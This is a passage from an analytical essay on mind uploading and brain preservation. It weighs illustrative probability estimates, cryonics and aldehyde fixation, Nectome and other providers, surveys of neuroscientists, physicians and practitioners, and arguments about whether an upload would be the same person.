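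Even for the dying, the sum leaves something out. Agar writes that a person either survives uploading or doesn't, but somebody could also survive into a life worse than death. A faulty emulation might be in constant distress, or its owner might refuse to switch it off. If *q* is the chance of such a life and *B* measures how bad it would be, uploading is worthwhile only when

*p* × *U* > *V* + *q* × *B*.

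With *V* at zero, a tiny chance of a good life is no longer enough unless it outweighs the chance of a terrible one. That depends largely on who would be running the computer.

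## What people alive now can expect

If advanced AI arrives in a person's lifetime, it would probably do most of the remaining research on uploading. Their chance of surviving as an upload therefore depends mainly on what happens after AI arrives, and only slightly on how slowly research moves before then. Slow research matters more to people who expect AI progress to stop. People who will die before AI can help could become uploads only through brain preservation. Several companies sell it, but it usually starts too late after death to work well.

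A person who hopes to survive as an upload has to be alive, or have a well-preserved brain, when uploading becomes possible. Researchers have to make the method work for individuals, not just for a typical human brain. Somebody has to give the person access, pay for the scan and the computer, and then treat the upload decently. The upload also has to be that person, not somebody new with the same memories. Faster research can produce the method sooner, but it won't determine who gets access or whether an upload is the same person.

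### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, and they only show how the parts fit together. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that advanced AI arrives in your lifetime. If it does, there is a 0.4 chance that people survive its arrival and that emulation of individuals follows before you die. If it doesn't, there is a 0.05 chance that researchers manage it in time anyway. Then

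chance of a method in time = (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.05) = 0.28 + 0.015 = 0.295.

About 95% of the total comes from futures with advanced AI. If uploading research is slow enough to lower the 0.05 for futures without advanced AI to 0.025, the total falls only to 0.2875. If the 0.4 for futures with advanced AI should be 0.2, the total falls by nearly half, to 0.155.

The 0.05 fits what neuroscientists expect. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 of them when somebody would first emulate a human brain. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2075 and a 50% chance by 2125. Someone who is 30 now would be nearly 80 in 2075, and an emulation of a chosen individual would probably come later than the first human one. The neuroscientists could also assume help from AI, so they might have given lower probabilities for a world without it.

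The 0.4 is much less certain, because it combines several guesses. People have to survive, whoever controls the AI has to want uploading, and the work has to finish before you die. Earlier estimates suggest that uploading would come a few years after advanced AI if people seriously pursue it, but nobody knows whether they will.

A method also has to be available to you, and the result has to be you. If each of those has a chance of 0.5,

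0.295 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.07.

Half is generous for identity. Using the one-third borrowed earlier from the PhilPapers survey would bring the result down to 0.05.

Multiplying these probabilities is valid only if each is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The 0.5 for access, for instance, has to be the chance of getting access in a world where uploading works, most likely because AI developed it. That world would probably be very rich, which would improve the odds of access, but a few people or machines might own most of the wealth.

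The identity factor also differs from the others because its answer is the same for every upload. If a destructive scan kills the person, it kills everyone who has one, and better microscopes won't change that.

The example is a bad argument for rushing AI because it includes only survival as an upload. Raising the 0.7 raises the total, but the calculation leaves out the ordinary years of life that people would lose if AI killed them.

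### When slow research would matter more

Slow research matters in proportion to the share of the total that comes from futures without advanced AI. The table varies the example's assumptions and, in each case, halves the chance of success without AI.

| Assumptions | Total | Total after halving | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.295 | 0.288 | 3% |
| Chance of advanced AI is 0.2 | 0.120 | 0.100 | 17% |
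| Chance of success after AI is 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.078 | 9% |
| Chance of success without AI is 0.2 | 0.340 | 0.310 | 9% |
| Chance of AI is 0.2 and chance of success after it is 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 33% |

The last row might describe someone who expects a long worldwide ban on advanced AI and thinks things would go badly if the ban failed. For that person, slow uploading research is a serious problem. But it is hard to hold that view by accident, because it requires pessimism about AI on two separate points.

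All of these rows assume that today's research doesn't help the AI later. If it does help, slow research also lowers the chance of success after AI, which has far more weight in the sum. The 2026 forum analysis of emulation includes a guess that the whole field's work over five years might save the AI a month. An 85-year-old American has a little under a 1% chance of dying in any given month, so saving a month would raise even their chance of living long enough to be uploaded by less than one percentage point. Saving a year would raise it by nearly ten points. The young have less to gain from speed, but anyone with a terminal illness could miss uploading by a few months.

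### Preserving a brain until the method exists

Brain preservation is meant to allow people who die before uploading is possible to be uploaded later. This depends on the preserved brain still holding the necessary information and on somebody looking after it until then.

The older approach is cryonics, or storage at very low temperatures. Cold slows chemical reactions, and Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that each 10°C of cooling halves their speed. By that rule, going from body temperature to the −196°C of liquid nitrogen would slow them by a factor of about ten million, so a century in storage would do as much chemical damage as five minutes at body temperature.

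Freezing would wreck the brain long before that, because ice crystals damage cells. Technicians therefore replace the blood with cryoprotectants, which work like antifreeze. As the body cools, the water in it sets into something like glass instead of forming crystals. But cryoprotectants also draw water out of cells, and the brain can shrink so much that researchers struggle to see whether the synapses have survived.

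In chemical preservation, technicians first fix the tissue by pumping aldehydes, the family of chemicals that includes formaldehyde, through the blood vessels. The aldehydes link neighbouring proteins and hold most of the cell's other contents in place. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation then adds cryoprotectants and cooling so that the tissue will keep for centuries.

This combination has the best evidence behind it. In the early 2010s the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity co-founded by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offered prizes for preserving a whole animal brain well enough to trace its wiring. Judges examined samples from across each brain under an electron microscope. The method won with a rabbit in 2016 and a pig in 2018. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, report that nobody has published comparable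 results for any other method, or shown this quality across an entire human brain. ("Biostasis" covers both cryonics and chemical preservation.)

The choice between the methods depends partly on what a person believes about identity. No known method can make cells work again after fixation. A fixed brain could still be uploaded, or perhaps machines far more advanced than today's could rebuild it molecule by molecule. Someone who thinks they survive only if their own brain works again has more reason to choose cryonics without aldehydes, even though the evidence that it preserves the wiring is weaker.

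### The minutes after death

A brain without blood flow starts to decay within minutes. The cells fall apart fairly slowly, but the blood vessels needed to carry preservation chemicals block up much faster.

Harms explains in *Nectome* that the brain's smallest vessels become blocked because, without oxygen, the cells lining them swell, trap blood cells and cause clots. This begins after a few minutes at normal temperatures. By 15 minutes, most of the brain is more or less permanently cut off, even if the patient was on blood thinners. Technicians then can't get fixative or antifreeze into large parts of the brain, and ice may shred those parts when the brain is frozen.

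Harms, an AI safety researcher and cryonics enthusiast, thinks there is a 90% chance that most cryonics clients are preserved more than a day after legal death, and only a 15% chance that the typical client's most important regions get enough cryoprotectant.

McKenzie and colleagues asked people in the field how long the brain's wiring lasts if someone cools the head within minutes of death. Most estimated that the chance of being unable to trace at least 95% of the synapses would reach 50% somewhere between a few hours and five days after death. The steepest rise came between 12 and 24 hours. These estimates set an outer limit on when preservation can begin, because the blood vessels may become useless for preserving the wiring before the wiring is lost.

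Nectome, an American company, now requires its procedure to start within 12 minutes of death. According to Future Timeline (2026), a team that met this limit in pigs found intact membranes and clearly defined synapses, and could follow fibres in three dimensions. The study did not try to recover brain activity or memory. When Nectome tried its procedure on a woman's donated brain in 2018, a delay of just a couple of hours had damaged the brain, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*.

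Hardly anyone can arrange for a trained team to reach them within minutes of death unless they choose when to die. Nectome therefore accepts only people who use medical aid in dying, where a doctor prescribes drugs that a terminally ill patient takes to end their life. In Oregon, patients must be expected to live less than six months. These requirements exclude people who die suddenly and many who die slowly.

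Dementia destroys the memories that preservation is supposed to save. *Four End-of-Life Options to Avoid Living with Advanced Dementia* (Gilbert, 2026) notes that aid in dying recently became legal in New York and Illinois, but that people hoping to avoid late-stage dementia don't meet the requirements. By the time someone with dementia has the required prognosis of six months or less to live, they may already have lost much of what they wanted to preserve.

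Even a planned preservation has to wait until the person's heart stops. In animal experiments, technicians can start pumping fixative while the animal is under deep anaesthesia and its heart is still beating. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie know of no country where it is legal to do this to a person (*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, 2026).

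### What people can buy in late 2026

In *Afterlife*, Costandi (2026) counts about half a dozen companies that offer to preserve brains or whole bodies. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000 and has more than 250 people in storage. Alcor, in Arizona, has a similar number. Harms estimates that providers worldwide preserve fewer than 50 people a year, out of roughly 60 million who die.

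Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page lists chemical fixation of the brain for $45,000, or $100,000 with the rest of the body. The organisation flies technicians to any death in the continental United States, but they take far longer than 12 minutes to arrive. If fixation isn't possible, it sometimes offers liquid nitrogen instead.

Nectome's founder, Aurelia Song, announced the company's planned procedure in her March 2026 essay *Less Dead*. Song expects to store people at −32°C, which would be far too warm for unfixed tissue. By the rule of thumb for chemical reactions, a century at that temperature would cause about as much chemical change as ten months at body temperature. The company sold places in advance, some for as little as $20,000, and hoped to start preserving people this year. In October, Costandi wrote that it still wasn't providing the service.

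The essay goes too far in arguing that Nectome has evidence that it preserves "all the information that would be needed for revival". The company has good evidence from animals that it preserves the brain's wiring and most of its molecules, which many neuroscientists think store memories. But nobody has recovered a memory from a preserved mammal's brain. Song also helped found Eon Systems, which exaggerated when it claimed to have uploaded a fly. Song's own description of the fly is much more careful.

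A preserved person also depends on an organisation lasting for decades. Slow uploading research puts people in storage at greater risk because it gives their provider more time to go bankrupt. If the risk of losing the body were 1% a year, an illustrative figure, the chance of it surviving would be 82% over 20 years and 37% over a century.

*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* says the oldest provider has operated continuously for 53 years, which is encouraging. But several of the first people frozen in the 1960s and 1970s thawed when the money ran out.

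### What doctors and scientists think

Three recent surveys give some idea of whether preservation could work.

| Who answered | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 312 neuroscientists, 2024 | Could somebody in theory decode at least some long-term memories from a brain preserved by the prize-winning method? | 41% (median) |
| The same neuroscientists | Could that brain, plus recordings from other members of its species, yield an emulation with the original's long-term memory? | 40% (median) |
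| 334 US physicians, 2025 | If a patient's brain is intact down to the synapses, does it still hold enough memory and personality that revival may one day be possible? | 25.5% (median) |
| 22 biostasis practitioners, 2025 | Will emulation ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025? | 62% (mean) |

The neuroscientists were either researchers who publish on the physical traces of memory or people who had presented at a computational neuroscience conference. Their median was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and around 75%, so relatively few people gave an estimate near it. The memory specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30% against 50%, but the difference could be due to chance. The median for a successful emulation rose from 40% to 62% if researchers could also record from the same animal before preserving its brain, which supports the worry that dead tissue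 leaves out something useful.

Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference presenters replied. The survey invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with a special interest in preservation probably weren't especially eager to take part. But respondents had to assume ideal preservation, so the results don't apply to someone who dies alone and isn't found until the next day.

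Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues recruited the physicians through Sermo, a website for verified health professionals, and paid them $28 or $43. The invitation mentioned preservation, so doctors who found the subject silly or disturbing could skip the survey. In answer to a broader question, 28% found it plausible that preservation could lead to revival and 47% found it implausible. Physicians who knew more about preservation tended to rate its chances higher. The evidence may have persuaded them, or enthusiasts may read more about preservation.

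The paper compares the 25.5% with results from cardiopulmonary resuscitation, after which about 22% of people whose hearts stop outside hospital survive long enough to be admitted. The comparison makes preservation look better than it should, because the resuscitation figure is based on actual survivors and so far nobody has survived preservation.

The practitioners know the most about the procedures but also have the most to gain from optimism, so the 62% is not a neutral estimate. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people through their own contacts and a biostasis conference, and 22 answered. Several of the people who wrote the study work for or run providers, and two of them, McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra, also co-wrote the other two surveys.

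Asked about their own case, or that of somebody they knew who had signed up, respondents estimated a 38% chance that the best current methods would be inadequate even if everything went perfectly. They put the chance of dying too far from a provider at 36%, of a badly performed procedure at 35%, of the organisation failing during storage at 33%, and of human extinction before revival at 32%. They rated six other dangers at 22% to 34% each.

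The survey doesn't give an overall chance of success, and any provider who quotes one is guessing. Multiplying all eleven chances of avoiding these dangers gives about 2%, but McKenzie and colleagues warn against doing so because the dangers are linked. If revival turns out to be easy, for example, a sloppy procedure or an hour's delay matters less. Some respondents also meant different things by failure. One counted a case as lost only if at least half of the mind had gone, on the grounds that "death is not all or nothing".

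### Why people draw different conclusions

A reader of this evidence could still reasonably think the slow pace of uploading research is very bad news. Most people who die in the next decade will get no help from advanced AI, and they have to choose a preservation method without knowing what a brain has to retain. Emulating a trained mouse and checking its memories would tell them whether today's methods are good enough. Among the practitioners, 19% said no indirect measurement of a preserved brain could convince them it had kept a person's memories. The illustrative sum leaves out the value of the mouse test because it counts research only as a way to bring the date forward.

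A healthy 30-year-old who expects advanced AI within ten or twenty years would expect to be 50 at most when it arrives, so today's slow progress on uploading may hardly matter to them, provided somebody uses the AI for uploading. If uploads can't compete with AI for work, employers have little reason to fund them, and curing diseases would help far more voters sooner. Uploading might therefore come last on a long list of priorities, even if AI could do it quickly.

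That leads to the view that survival depends mostly on who controls AI. In the example, raising the chance of success after AI from 0.4 to 0.43 would add more to the total than the whole chance of uploading without AI. By this reasoning, a person who wants to be uploaded should worry less about microscopes than about whether AI is safe and whether ordinary people keep any say over it. One practitioner expected "AI dominance, a scenario which I do not expect to include revival". Another gave a 15% chance that revival would stay too expensive for so long that everyone forgot about the people awaiting it.

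Control matters even more after a successful upload, because whoever runs the computer can pause, copy or alter the person on it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this danger is worse for people who believe the upload would really be them. To address it, Nectome's founder asks clients what should happen if the company is about to lose custody of their bodies. They can choose cremation or stay preserved and accept the risk of an unknown new custodian. A client could also insist that nobody upload them until a thousand other people have been uploaded and are happy with the result.

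Others hope for longer biological lives, which also depend heavily on AI. *Structural brain preservation* (2024), a review of the field, says medicine is unlikely to slow ageing enough in the next few decades to extend the maximum lifespan much. The Metaculus forecasters were far more hopeful about life extension in the first five years after advanced AI, and much more hopeful about it than about uploading.

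Another advantage of medicine is that nobody doubts that a patient cured of heart disease is the same patient. Suppose that, once AI arrives, medical treatment has the same 0.4 chance as uploading of arriving in time, and that the chance of access is again 0.5. The result is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14, about twice the example's final figure for uploading, because the calculation leaves out the chance that the survivor is you. Longer life would also give people more time to wait for uploading, or to decide against it.

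But some biological proposals are no better founded than uploading. MIT Technology Review's *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) describes the surgeon Sergio Canavero's plan to transplant a person's head onto a new body. His latest evidence is three pigs that could stand and walk unsteadily after surgeons cut and rejoined their spinal cords. Grégoire Courtine, a specialist in spinal rehabilitation, says we should "pay zero attention". Even if the operation worked, the patient would still have an ageing brain.

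The bleakest view is that uploading is not a way to survive. For someone who holds it, the chance of an upload being them is close to zero, so the final figure is too, however fast the research goes. They might still value an upload that could finish their book or comfort their children. Even among the practitioners, 23% at least leaned towards thinking an emulation wouldn't count as revival, although 73% leaned the other way.

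Hayworth makes the opposing case in the essay *killed by bad philosophy*, which opens with a patient who has an inoperable aneurysm and is offered an untested operation. Most of us would take that chance if the alternative were certain death. The comparison is fair with respect to risk. But a patient who wakes up from surgery has the same brain as before, and the two sides disagree about whether that matters.

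One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation would keep the original's opinions, including those about uploading. An enthusiast's upload would wake up delighted, while a sceptic's might wake up convinced that the real person was dead and that they were an impostor. Neither reaction would show whether the person had survived, but the sceptic's upload would have to live with that belief. Anyone who doubts that uploading is survival should therefore leave clear instructions about whether they may be uploaded.
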